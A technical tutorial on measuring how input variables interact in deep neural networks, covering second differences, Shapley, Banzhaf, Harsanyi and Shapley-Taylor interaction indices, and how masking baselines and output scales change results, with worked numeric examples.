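# Measuring how input variables interact in deep neural networks

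## What an interaction between inputs is

In machine learning, input variables interact when their joint effect on a model's output differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, a high drug dose might raise a predicted risk only in patients with a poor kidney reading, so the rise depends on both values. Deep neural networks pass an input through many layers of simple computations, using weights learned from training data. They can contain a very large number of interactions, which people cannot identify just by looking at the weights. Researchers therefore measure interactions, most often by removing parts of the input and recording how the output changes.

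The measurement starts with one trained network, whose weights stay fixed, and one input. The network must produce a single number, its scalar output. For a classifier, this is usually the score of one class. *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2020) used the score of the correct class just before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. A language model that writes free text has no ready-made score of this kind, so *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) used the negative log-perplexity of the model's original answer, which falls when a change to the input makes that answer less probable.

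The next job is to cut the input into input variables, the units whose effects are under study: words, image patches, lab values. Masking a variable means replacing it with a stand-in, the baseline value, so that the network no longer receives its information. Zhang and colleagues put a vector of zeros in place of a masked word, while Kang and colleagues put in a special mask token. (Different stand-ins can give different results, which makes the choice a problem of its own.)

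N is the set of all n variables, and S is any subset of it. The value function v(S) is the network's output when only the variables in S are left unmasked, so v(N) is the output on the original input and v(∅) is the output with everything masked. Each variable is either in S or not, so there are 2ⁿ values. If each word is a variable, a six-word sentence has 64 values and a twenty-word sentence has over a million. Many papers call the variables players and a subset a coalition, terms from cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group should divide what they earn together.

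### What a double negative does to word scores

In an example from Kang and colleagues, a sentiment classifier scores the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive. When "never" is masked, the classifier scores the remaining words ("Her acting … fails to impress") as negative.

Some invented round scores illustrate how this affects an explanation that gives each word one number. The other four words stay unmasked throughout.

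| Unmasked, of the two words | Sentiment score |
|---|---|
| neither | +1 |
| "never" only | −2 |
| "fails" only | −2 |
| both | +2 |

Adding "never" changes the score by −3 (from +1 to −2) when "fails" is masked, and by +4 (from −2 to +2) when "fails" is present. A method that reports one number per word has to combine these changes, usually by averaging them, which gives +0.5. By symmetry, "fails" also gets +0.5. Both words then look slightly positive, although either one without the other makes the sentence negative. This happens with real methods. Kang and colleagues report that single-word attribution gives positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails".

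The missing information is the gap between −3 and +4. It has a standard formula, the second difference. For variables i and j, and a set T of other variables that stay unmasked, it is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T).$$

For the two words this gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7, which is also 4 − (−3). Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, point out that the second difference is always what j adds when i is present minus what j adds when i is absent, and that swapping i and j doesn't change it. If the two variables act additively, j adds the same amount whether or not i is present, so the second difference is zero.

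A positive second difference indicates synergy, where the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, and a negative one indicates redundancy, where it is smaller. Kang and colleagues found both when they asked a vision-language model what a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball showed. Image patches of the dog and patches of the ball had positive interactions, so together they supported the answer "A dog playing with a basketball" by more than the sum of their separate contributions. Patches from different parts of the dog had negative interactions, because seeing more of the dog adds less once some of it is visible.

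*An interaction index for multichoice games* (Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2018) gives a rough reading of the sign for decision analysis, where the variables are criteria for a choice. A positive sign means that the criteria behave like an AND (all of them have to be satisfied), and a negative sign means that they behave like an OR (one is enough). But *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) observes that two opposite kinds of logic can produce the same negative number. Take an OR of two switches that are both on, with "off" as the baseline for each. The second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and the switches are substitutes. Now take an AND where switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off, with the opposite settings as the baseline. Unmasking switch 1 alone gives an output of 1, and the other three combinations give 0, so the second difference is again −1. Here, though,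 switch 2 blocks the effect of switch 1 by being off, rather than substituting for it. The sign also depends on which way the output scale runs. If two words together make a review much worse than their separate effects would suggest, their second difference on a positivity score is negative, even though we would ordinarily say that they reinforce each other.

Averaging can erase an effect entirely, as well as mislead about its sign. In *Explaining Explanations*, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) built a network that computes XOR, so its output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on and low otherwise. They explained it with Integrated Gradients, a method that scores individual variables using the network's derivatives. The scores were the same with both inputs on as with both off, even though two strong effects cancel in the first case and nothing happens in the second. An interaction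 score distinguishes the cases, since with both inputs on the second difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

Networks also differ in which interactions they learn. Janizek and colleagues compared two sentiment classifiers on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pre-trained transformer (the architecture behind current language models), predicted positive with 98.2% confidence, while a smaller convolutional network trained from scratch predicted negative with 97.6% confidence. "Not" and "bad" interacted positively in the transformer, whereas the convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". An expert who used the visual analysis tool *M2Lens* (2021) to inspect another sentiment model noticed a similar failure with double negations. Each negative counted against the sentence separately, although the two together were slightly positive.

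Much larger models still mishandle negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent language models give the same answer with and without negation in 37–71% of cases. Asked what is not the capital of Spain, for example, a model may answer "Madrid". They trace part of the problem to a mechanism that suppresses the original answer, but sometimes too weakly. If so, the word "not" does interact with the rest of the question, but not strongly enough to change the answer.

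### Three variables, eight numbers

With two variables there is one second difference. With three there is already a complication, and a small invented game is enough to show it. (Here v(12) is short for v({1,2}), and so on.)

| Unmasked variables | Output v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 8 |

The strength of the interaction between variables 1 and 2 depends on whether variable 3 is masked. With variable 3 masked, the second difference is v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅) = 6 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 3. With variable 3 unmasked, it is v(123) − v(13) − v(23) + v(3) = 8 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 5. Both values are correct, so giving the pair a single interaction strength requires choosing which contexts to count and how much weight to give each.

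Whether two variables interact at all can depend on the context. For variables 1 and 3, the second difference is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 when variable 2 is masked and 8 − 6 − 2 + 2 = 2 when it is unmasked. For variables 2 and 3, it is likewise 0 when variable 1 is masked and 2 when it is unmasked. Someone who tested variable 3 against each of the others with the remaining variable masked would wrongly conclude that it interacts with neither.

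A pair among n variables has 2ⁿ⁻² contexts, which makes two in this game, sixteen for a pair of words in a six-word sentence, and 262,144 for a pair among twenty variables. Context also matters in ordinary data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, give the example of two eyes in a photograph, whose interaction depends on how much of the surrounding face is visible. In a medical-insurance model that Oh analysed, smoking had a large effect of its own and also interacted with the person's other data, and this interaction changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

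Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, proposed averaging the second difference over all contexts. In the three-variable game, averaging 3 and 5 with equal weights gives 4. A rule that assigns one number to a set of variables in this way is an interaction index. There are several such indices because the contexts can be weighted in several defensible ways.

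### The Shapley value and what it conceals

The best-known way to assign a number to each individual variable is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To compute it for a network, we start with every variable masked, unmask them one at a time, and record how much the output changes at each step. A variable's Shapley value is the average change from unmasking it over all possible orders, of which there are six in the three-variable game.

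| Order of unmasking | Variable 1 adds | Variable 2 adds | Variable 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3.17** | **4.17** | **0.67** |

Written over subsets instead of orders, the same average is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

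where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i.

Its popularity rests on a uniqueness result. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions at once:

- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, so are its scores.
- Dummy: a variable that adds the same amount in every context gets exactly that amount.
- Symmetry: two variables that contribute equally in every context get equal scores.
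- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), here 8.

These conditions don't require the scores to show how variables work together, and the scores don't show it. In a second network, variable 1 might always add 3.17, variable 2 always add 4.17 and variable 3 always add 0.67, whatever else is unmasked. This network would have no interactions, but its Shapley values would be identical to those in the table. The two networks would respond differently to masking. Without variable 1, the additive network would output 4.83, while the original outputs v(23) = 2.

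The score for variable 3 is more misleading. Variable 3 adds 2 when both other variables are present and nothing otherwise, but its score of 0.67 makes it look like a weak but independent influence.

*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng et al., 2023) shows that the Shapley value divides each joint effect equally among the variables that take part in it. In the game, variable 1 contributes 1 on its own, variables 1 and 2 together add an extra 3, and all three together add a further 2 that no smaller group accounts for. Variable 1 receives its own 1, half of the 3 and a third of the 2. Its Shapley value is therefore 3.17, a total that doesn't show how much came from each effect.

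The same division causes a conflict between a group's score and its members' scores, which Zheng and colleagues set out to explain. Suppose an analyst treats variables 1 and 2 as one unit, as one might with two fragments of a word. The unit adds 6 if it comes before variable 3 and 8 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 7. The members' separate scores add up to 7.33. The network is the same in both cases, but the three-way effect of 2 is now split two ways instead of three, so variables 1 and 2 together receive half of it instead of two thirds.

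Oh gives some figures on how often this matters in practice for tabular data, drawn from eight datasets and six families of model. Oh labelled each variable by how it acted in a given prediction, for example on its own, amplified by other variables, or made redundant by them. Among pairs of variables with nearly identical scores from SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, 45–57% received different labels. The exact share must depend on the thresholds in the labelling rules, but figures this large are hard to reconcile with the idea that variables with equal scores play equal roles.

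### Where the idea comes from

The theory is much older than its use on neural networks. John Harsanyi introduced dividends in 1959 and returned to them in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (Harsanyi, 1963). A coalition's dividend is the part of its worth that no smaller coalition inside it accounts for, like the 3 and the 2 above. Dehez (2015) recounts in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* that Harsanyi showed that splitting every dividend equally among its coalition's members gives the Shapley value.

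Owen proposed an index for the interaction of a pair. Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it about twenty years later, in 1993, for decision analysis, and Grabisch extended it to larger sets in 1997. When Grabisch and Roubens gave axioms for the index in 1999, they wrote that, as far as they knew, cooperative game theory had never considered interaction. Fujimoto and colleagues later credited Owen with the index.

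An early application to networks, *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan et al., 2004), examined how the elements inside a network, such as its neurons, jointly contribute to its function. Research on interactions between the inputs of deep networks emerged from 2018 to 2020. In 2018, Tsang, Cheng and Liu derived these interactions from a network's learned weights, and Murdoch, Liu and Yu derived them from the internal gates of LSTMs, a type of network for sequences. In 2020, Janizek and colleagues introduced a method based on second derivatives that does not depend on a specific architecture. The same year, *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* adopted the full game-theoretic set-up, with the network as the game and the words of a sentence as its players.

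## Choosing the variables, the masking and the output scale

Before computing any interaction index, an analyst has to choose which parts of the input count as variables, what replaces a masked variable, and which scale to measure the output on. The network does not determine these choices. Changing any of them can create an interaction, remove one or reverse its sign, even if the network and the input stay the same.

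### Which units count as variables

An image of a million pixels has 2^1,000,000 masked versions, and a single pixel rarely means much on its own. Analysts therefore group pixels into patches, word fragments into words, or patches into annotated parts such as a bird's forehead, eyes and beak. Some medical studies treat a whole data type as one variable. If the two variables are a tissue image and the patient's gene-activity measurements, v has only four values and there is one interaction to measure.

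Grouping variables hides the interactions within each group. Suppose we merge variables 1 and 2 of the earlier three-variable game into one unit. Their interaction becomes part of the unit's own effect, which is 6. The second difference between the unit and variable 3 is v(123) − v(12) − v(3) + v(∅) = 8 − 6 − 0 + 0 = 2. This is the game's three-way effect, which now appears as a pairwise interaction. Similarly, a study with one variable per data type can find almost no interaction in a network that depends heavily on combinations of genes, because those combinations fall within a single variable. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that scores for pixels, image regions, tokens and words are not directly comparable unless the author states the grouping. The encoding of the variables also matters, a point that Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) make about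 single-variable scores in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*.

In return, grouping saves a lot of computation. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) cuts an image into four quadrants, computes their Shapley values from 16 network calls, and then cuts up only the quadrants whose value exceeds a threshold. In a 1,024 × 1,024 image, ten rounds find a single relevant pixel in at most 160 calls. The method's guarantee assumes that the label is positive whenever any part of the image contains the thing sought, as when one infected cell makes a blood smear "infected". Outside such settings, a quadrant with strong evidence both for and against the label can score near zero, and the search would then skip it and any interactions inside it.

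Another way to reduce the number of masked inputs is to keep only some of the units. Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models*, studied a breast-cancer network whose patients had an average of 523 tissue patches each. They kept the six patches with the highest attention weights and added eight clinical variables, which makes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 masked inputs. For the patient they show, interactions occurred among patches and among clinical variables but never between the two, though this result covers only the six selected patches and not the whole slide.

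### What replaces a masked variable

Masking is meant to remove information without adding any. In the usual notation, x_S is the unmasked part of the input, f is the network and b is a list of baseline values. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to fill in the masked part.

| Masking scheme | Value function v(S) | Main difficulty |
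|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (zero, dataset mean, black patch, [MASK] token) | f(x_S, b) | The result depends on an arbitrary b |
| Marginal draws: masked values come from random cases in the data | average of f(x_S, X_rest) | Draws can produce impossible combinations |
| Conditional draws: masked values come from cases that match the unmasked ones | average of f(X) given X_S = x_S | Relationships in the data get mixed with the network's behaviour, and the analyst has to estimate them |

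(A fourth scheme, which Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) use in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, sets variables by intervening in a causal model of the data. It needs that causal model. Confusingly, some papers also call marginal draws "interventional".)

The choice of baseline b can change both the size and the sign of a measured interaction. For a network that multiplies its two inputs, f = x₁x₂, the second difference with fixed baselines is (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂). When both inputs are 1, baselines of 0 give an interaction of 1, and baselines of 0.5 give 0.25. The interaction is 0 if either baseline is 1, and −1 if one baseline is 0 and the other is 2.

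When a variable already equals its baseline, masking it changes nothing, so its measured interactions with other variables are all zero. Continuous variables rarely equal their baseline, but yes/no variables often do, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) warns that with such inputs it is easy to mask out interactions by accident. If the baseline is "non-smoker", smoking status will show no interactions for a non-smoker, however much the network's prediction depends on combining it with age.

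Interactions also seem harder to estimate than single-variable scores under an awkward baseline. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) fits a small substitute model to a network's outputs on masked inputs and computes scores from that model. On small graphs from a mutagenicity dataset, its single-variable scores had a cosine similarity of at least 0.976 to the exact values (1 is a perfect match), whether masked entries were set to the mean, zero or one. For pairs, the similarity was about 0.87 with the mean or zero and 0.72 with ones. Each set of scores was compared with the exact values for its own baseline, so these figures don't show whether the baselines agree with one another. They probably don't agree well, since the output varied about thirty times as much with ones as with the mean.

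### Inputs unlike anything in training

A photograph with black squares in it is unlike anything most image networks saw in training. When Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of ordinary photographs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, the predictions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network was apparently classifying the pattern of squares. With a quarter of the image blacked out, its predictions had little relation to what was still visible.

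Masking patches in black can create apparent interactions that don't come from the original photograph. For example, a network might lower its score by 1 whenever the image contains any black patch, and otherwise ignore its input. For any two patches, with the rest of the image visible, the second difference is then 0 − (−1) − (−1) + (−1) = 1, so every pair of patches appears to work in synergy.

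A vision transformer handles an image as a set of patches, so Jain and colleagues could leave patches out instead of painting over them, and the predictions mostly stayed sensible. Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out also helped considerably, but the analyst is then explaining a different network. For text, a [MASK] token is a natural choice if the model was trained with it. Deleting words is an alternative, but it shifts the positions of the remaining words.

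Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a medical example of the problem in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. A transformer correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor", then switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. Their repair takes little compute and leaves the network unchanged. It applies a linear correction to the class scores, fitted to make the prediction on a masked input match the prediction on the original. Across eight medical datasets, this often reduced the change in predictions caused by masking more than retraining did, while replacing black patches with the mean colour gave inconsistent results.

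Sridhar and colleagues tested the correction on single-variable scores, and it needs care when applied to interactions. If every masked input gets the same correction, its constant term cancels in the second difference, and the corrected interaction is a weighted sum of the interactions in the raw class scores. But they recommend a separate correction for each share of masked variables. The four terms of a second difference then do not all get the same correction, and the differences between corrections can look like an interaction. The training target is also a problem, because masking the tumour ought to change the prediction, and a correction trained to pull every masked prediction towards the original may undo some of that change.

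### Correlated variables

Marginal draws avoid black squares, but they don't account for correlations between variables. Masking a child's weight might replace it with an adult's, and the network then has to extrapolate to a patient who could not exist. Conditional draws avoid this by taking weights only from children of a similar age.

However, conditional draws can indicate interactions that the network doesn't contain. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) works through the simplest case, a network that adds two inputs, f = x₁ + x₂. Suppose that both inputs average 0, have equal spread and have a correlation of 0.8, and that both equal 1 in the example being explained. With only x₁ unmasked, the expected value of x₂ is 0.8, so v(1) = 1.8. By symmetry v(2) = 1.8, while v(12) = 2 and v(∅) = 0. The second difference is 2 − 1.8 − 1.8 + 0 = −1.6, which indicates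 strong redundancy even though the network only adds its inputs. With marginal draws, the second difference is 0.

x₂ can get an interaction even if the network ignores it. If f = x₁, for example, knowing x₂ still helps to guess x₁, so v(2) = 0.8 and the second difference is 1 − 1 − 0.8 + 0 = −0.8.

Both answers are valid. The redundancy is real in the data, because someone who knows one variable learns less from the other. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends marginal draws for explaining a model and conditional draws for exploring relationships in the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws the same distinction. Most questions in this field are about what a network computes, which favours marginal draws or a fixed baseline. When variables are strongly correlated, though, a large interaction under marginal draws may come from the network's behaviour on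 impossible cases, so it is worth checking how many of the draws are plausible.

### Learning the baseline values

One can try to learn baseline values instead of choosing them by hand. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that a wrong baseline makes simple logic look complicated. Take f = (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at the input x₁ = 3, x₂ = 4. With baselines of 2 and 3, the output is 1 when both variables are unmasked and 0 otherwise, so a single interaction of 1 explains the output. With baselines of 1 and 1, the same output splits into a constant of 2, separate effects of −4 and −3, and an interaction of 6. In general, m wrong baselines can split one such product into as many as 2^m terms.

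They therefore define the best baseline values as those that leave the fewest salient patterns, meaning interactions stronger than a chosen threshold. Counting all of these takes too much computation, so in practice the training penalises the effects that variables have when few others are unmasked, which discourages interactions among small sets of variables.

One study compared masking schemes by masking random parts of 20 handwritten digits (MNIST) and 20 small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). It measured how much interaction strength remained as a fraction of the strength in the original image, after subtracting what white noise produces. Lower values are meant to indicate a better scheme.

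| Images | Zero | Mean | Blur | Conditional | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

A value above 1, as for zero-masking on MNIST, means that the masked images had more interaction strength than the originals. The ranking of the simple schemes also changes between the datasets. The mean does well on digits but worst on photographs.

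The learned baselines score best in both rows, but this is close to guaranteed because they are trained to suppress interactions and the score improves when there are fewer of them. For a single input, setting every baseline equal to the input itself trivially meets the training goal, because masking then changes nothing and all interactions vanish. Sharing baselines across many inputs rules out that exact solution, but training may still move the baselines toward it.

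Other experiments are less circular. On 100 artificial formulas whose correct baselines were 0 or 1, the method recovered at least 98% of the baselines, and on a second set of formulas it recovered 87–92%. These formulas consist largely of products and similar terms, which have a simplest explanation by construction, but a trained network may not have one. Ren and colleagues also started the baselines from adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a network, and checked whether learning moved them back towards the originals. The distance fell from 2.33 to 0.43 on digits in one network, but only from 1.19 to 1.11 on colour photographs.

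Learned baselines may well help make an explanation readable, but they are poor evidence for the claim that networks rely on only a few interactions, because they are trained to keep the number of interactions small. Anyone making that claim should show that it also holds with baselines chosen in advance.

### Log-odds or probability

Suppose a network predicts a disease, and two risk factors each add 1 to the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. A patient with neither factor has log-odds of −2. One factor raises this to −1 and both raise it to 0, so the interaction is 0 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The corresponding probabilities are 0.119, 0.269, 0.269 and 0.5, and the same calculation gives an interaction of about 0.08. The factors therefore show synergy in probability even though the network only adds their effects on the log-odds.

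The curve that converts log-odds into probability is steepest at 0.5 and flattens out at both ends. The sign of the interaction therefore depends on the patient's starting probability.

| Log-odds with neither factor | Probability: neither | One factor | Both | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.500 | +0.08 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 | −0.08 |

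On a log-probability scale, the kind that Kang and colleagues used for language models, the interaction for the patient in the top row is about −0.19. So the same two factors show synergy on the probability scale, no interaction on the log-odds scale and redundancy on the log-probability scale.

Epidemiologists have argued for decades about which scale to use when measuring interaction. Teaching slides from UCSF (2017) give the risk of disease as 0.0011 for people exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 0.0067 for asbestos alone, 0.0095 for smoking alone and 0.0450 for both. On the additive scale, the interaction is +0.0299. On the multiplicative scale, asbestos multiplies the risk by 6.1 and smoking by 8.6, so without interaction the two together would multiply it by 53. They actually multiply it by 41, so the interaction is negative on this scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation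 using observational data* points out that if two variables both cause an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one of these two scales.

Some interactions keep their sign when the output scale changes. In the invented scores for "Her acting never fails to impress", adding "never" lowered the score when "fails" was masked and raised it when "fails" was present. Any scale that preserves the order of the outputs keeps one change negative and the other positive, so the second difference stays positive. Epidemiologists call this a qualitative or crossover interaction, and it is the kind to look for when it is unclear which scale to use.

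Otherwise the scale should depend on the question. Log-odds suit questions about what the network has learned to combine, because a classifier typically adds up its evidence before a final nonlinear step converts the total into a probability. Probability suits decisions about patients. A treatment that can reach only some people should go where it prevents the most cases, which depends on absolute risk. Thompson et al. (2023), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction*, quote a statement in the STROBE guidelines for reporting observational studies that there is a consensus for using the additive scale in public health and clinical decisions. The guidelines' commentary, *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, adds that neither scale points to a particular biological mechanism.

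*Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (2026) describes its interaction weights as contributions to the probability of the disease, but its formula adds them up before converting the total to a probability. The weights are therefore contributions to log-odds, and a weight of 0.5 raises the probability by far less than fifty percentage points.

### Hazard and survival

Models of how long patients live must also account for time. The hazard is the risk of death at a given moment among those still alive, and the survival function is the probability of living past a given time. In the standard Cox model, the effects of risk factors add up in the logarithm of the hazard, so they multiply the hazard itself.

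If two factors each double the hazard and together quadruple it, their interaction in log-hazard is zero. In hazard it is not. Relative to a patient with neither factor, the hazards for patients with neither, each one alone and both are 1, 2, 2 and 4, which gives an interaction of 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1. At a time when 90% of patients with neither factor are alive, the survival probabilities, in the same order, are 0.90, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.66, and the interaction is −0.06. Much later, when 37% of that group are alive, the probabilities are 0.37, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.02, and the interaction is +0.11. The interaction in survival changes sign over time even though the factors' effects on log-hazard are additive and constant.

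Langbein and colleagues prove that a Cox model with purely additive effects shows interactions on the hazard and survival scales, and they reproduce this in simulations. They regard log-hazard as the scale that reflects the model's real structure, and hazard and survival as clinically relevant. Log-hazard is therefore the scale to use for checking whether a network has learned that two factors work together, while a doctor estimating how much they jointly lower a patient's chance of living five years needs the survival scale, with the time stated.

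### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that score input variables, and its first four items cover the decisions in this section. They regard dependence on the baseline as a fault only if a researcher conceals the baseline or presents the result as the only possible one. For interactions, whose sign can flip, disclosure alone seems too little. A report should state:

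- what the variables are, how many there are, how the analyst grouped them, and what happened to any part of the input that was not a variable
- the exact stand-in for a masked variable or, for random draws, their source, their number and whether they depend on the unmasked variables
- the training goal, if the baseline values are learned
- the scalar output and its scale, including the class for a classifier and the time for a survival model
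- whether the main interactions keep their sign under a second reasonable masking scheme and a second scale

A study can report its variables, masking and output scale in a few lines. A hospital study might write: "The output is the log-odds of death within 30 days. The variables are 12 lab values and the drug dose. We replace masked values with those of 200 random training patients. The interaction between dose and kidney function is positive, and it stays positive if we use probability as the output scale or dataset means as baselines."

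## Choosing an interaction index

Once an analyst has fixed the variables, the masking and the output scale, each subset S of the variables has one number v(S). All the indices in this section are computed from these numbers, but they produce different scores because they weight the contexts differently. They are easiest to compare by starting from the Harsanyi interaction, since each of the others shares out Harsanyi interactions among smaller sets.

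### The Harsanyi interaction

The Harsanyi interaction of a set S is the dividend from the first section, applied to a network: the part of the output that appears only when every variable in S is present. Its formula is

$$a(S)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(L).$$

For one variable this is v(i) − v(∅). For a pair it is the second difference with all other variables masked. For a triple it is the amount by which a pair's second difference changes when the third variable is unmasked.

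In the three-variable game from the first section, variables 1, 2 and 3 have Harsanyi interactions of 1, 2 and 0. The pair {1,2} has 3, the other two pairs have 0, and the triple has 5 − 3 = 2. The Harsanyi interactions of all subsets of S add up to v(S), so v(12) = 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and v(123) = 8. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens point out in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* that only one set of numbers has this property. The Harsanyi interactions therefore contain the same information as the original outputs.

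Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, interpret each Harsanyi interaction as an AND. For example, in "he is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together push a language network towards the meaning "beginner", and masking either word removes the effect. They also question this reading, because any function of masked inputs has Harsanyi interactions that add up to its output. The sum alone is therefore no evidence that a network has learned a meaningful combination.

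Fujimoto and colleagues stress that a score of zero for a set means that its members have no *simultaneous* interaction, and that smaller groups inside the set may still interact. The effect can also belong to a larger set. In the game, the pair {1,3} scores 0 because variables 1 and 3 interact only when variable 2 is present, so their effect belongs to the triple.

Twenty variables have over a million Harsanyi interactions. One way to shorten the list is to keep only the strong interactions, which a later section covers. The other is to report scores only for small sets, such as single variables and pairs, and include the effects of larger sets in those scores.

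### Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

The second difference extends to sets of any size. With the variables in T unmasked, the joint effect of S is

$$\Delta_S v(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T\cup L)=\sum_{L\subseteq T}a(S\cup L).$$

The right-hand side explains why context matters: each variable unmasked in T can bring in larger Harsanyi interactions that include S.

The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over random orders. Treat the variables in S as a single unit, unmask everything in a random order, and record the joint effect of S at the moment when the unit's turn comes. The average is

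$$I_{\text{Sh}}(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T)=\sum_{R\supseteq S}\frac{a(R)}{|R|-|S|+1}.$$

The last expression gives the redistribution. A larger set R adds to the score of S only if the rest of R is already unmasked when the unit is unmasked. The unit must therefore come last among |R| − |S| + 1 items, which happens with the probability given by the fraction. In the game, {1,2} gets its own 3 plus half of the triple's 2, for a score of 4. The other two pairs get 1 each.

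The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context the same weight:

$$I_{\text{B}}(S)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-|S|}}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\Delta_S v(T)=\sum_{R\supseteq S}\frac{a(R)}{2^{\,|R|-|S|}}.$$

This amounts to masking each variable outside S independently with probability 1/2, so the share halves with each additional member of R. The pairs again get 4, 1 and 1.

For single variables, the first index is the Shapley value (3.17, 4.17 and 0.67) and the second is the Banzhaf value (3, 4 and 0.5). Once pairs are included, the scores from either index no longer add up to the output. The three Shapley values already add up to the output of 8, so adding the pair scores counts the same effects again.

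### Three indices that add up to the output

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, wanted scores for sets of up to k variables that add up to v(N) − v(∅). Their solution leaves every set smaller than k with its Harsanyi interaction and moves all larger effects to the sets of size k. For those,

$$I_{\text{ST}}(S)=\frac{k}{n}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1}\Delta_S v(T)=\sum_{R\supseteq S}\frac{a(R)}{\binom{|R|}{k}}.$$

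The binomial coefficient is the number of size-k subsets of R, so dividing by it gives each subset an equal share. With k = 2, the triple's 2 is split equally among the three pairs. The pairs end up with 3.67, 0.67 and 0.67, and the single variables keep 1, 2 and 0. The name comes from the Taylor series in calculus, which has exact low-order terms followed by a remainder that contains everything else.

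*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* starts from the Shapley values and corrects them in steps. Its "n-Shapley values" use n for the largest set reported, which is k here. At each step, sets of the new largest size get their Shapley interaction index, and the smaller sets are adjusted so that the total stays the same:

$$\Phi^k(S)=\begin{cases}I_{\text{Sh}}(S) & |S|=k\\[2pt] \Phi^{k-1}(S)+B_{k-|S|}\displaystyle\sum_{R\supset S,\,|R|=k}I_{\text{Sh}}(R) & |S|<k.\end{cases}$$

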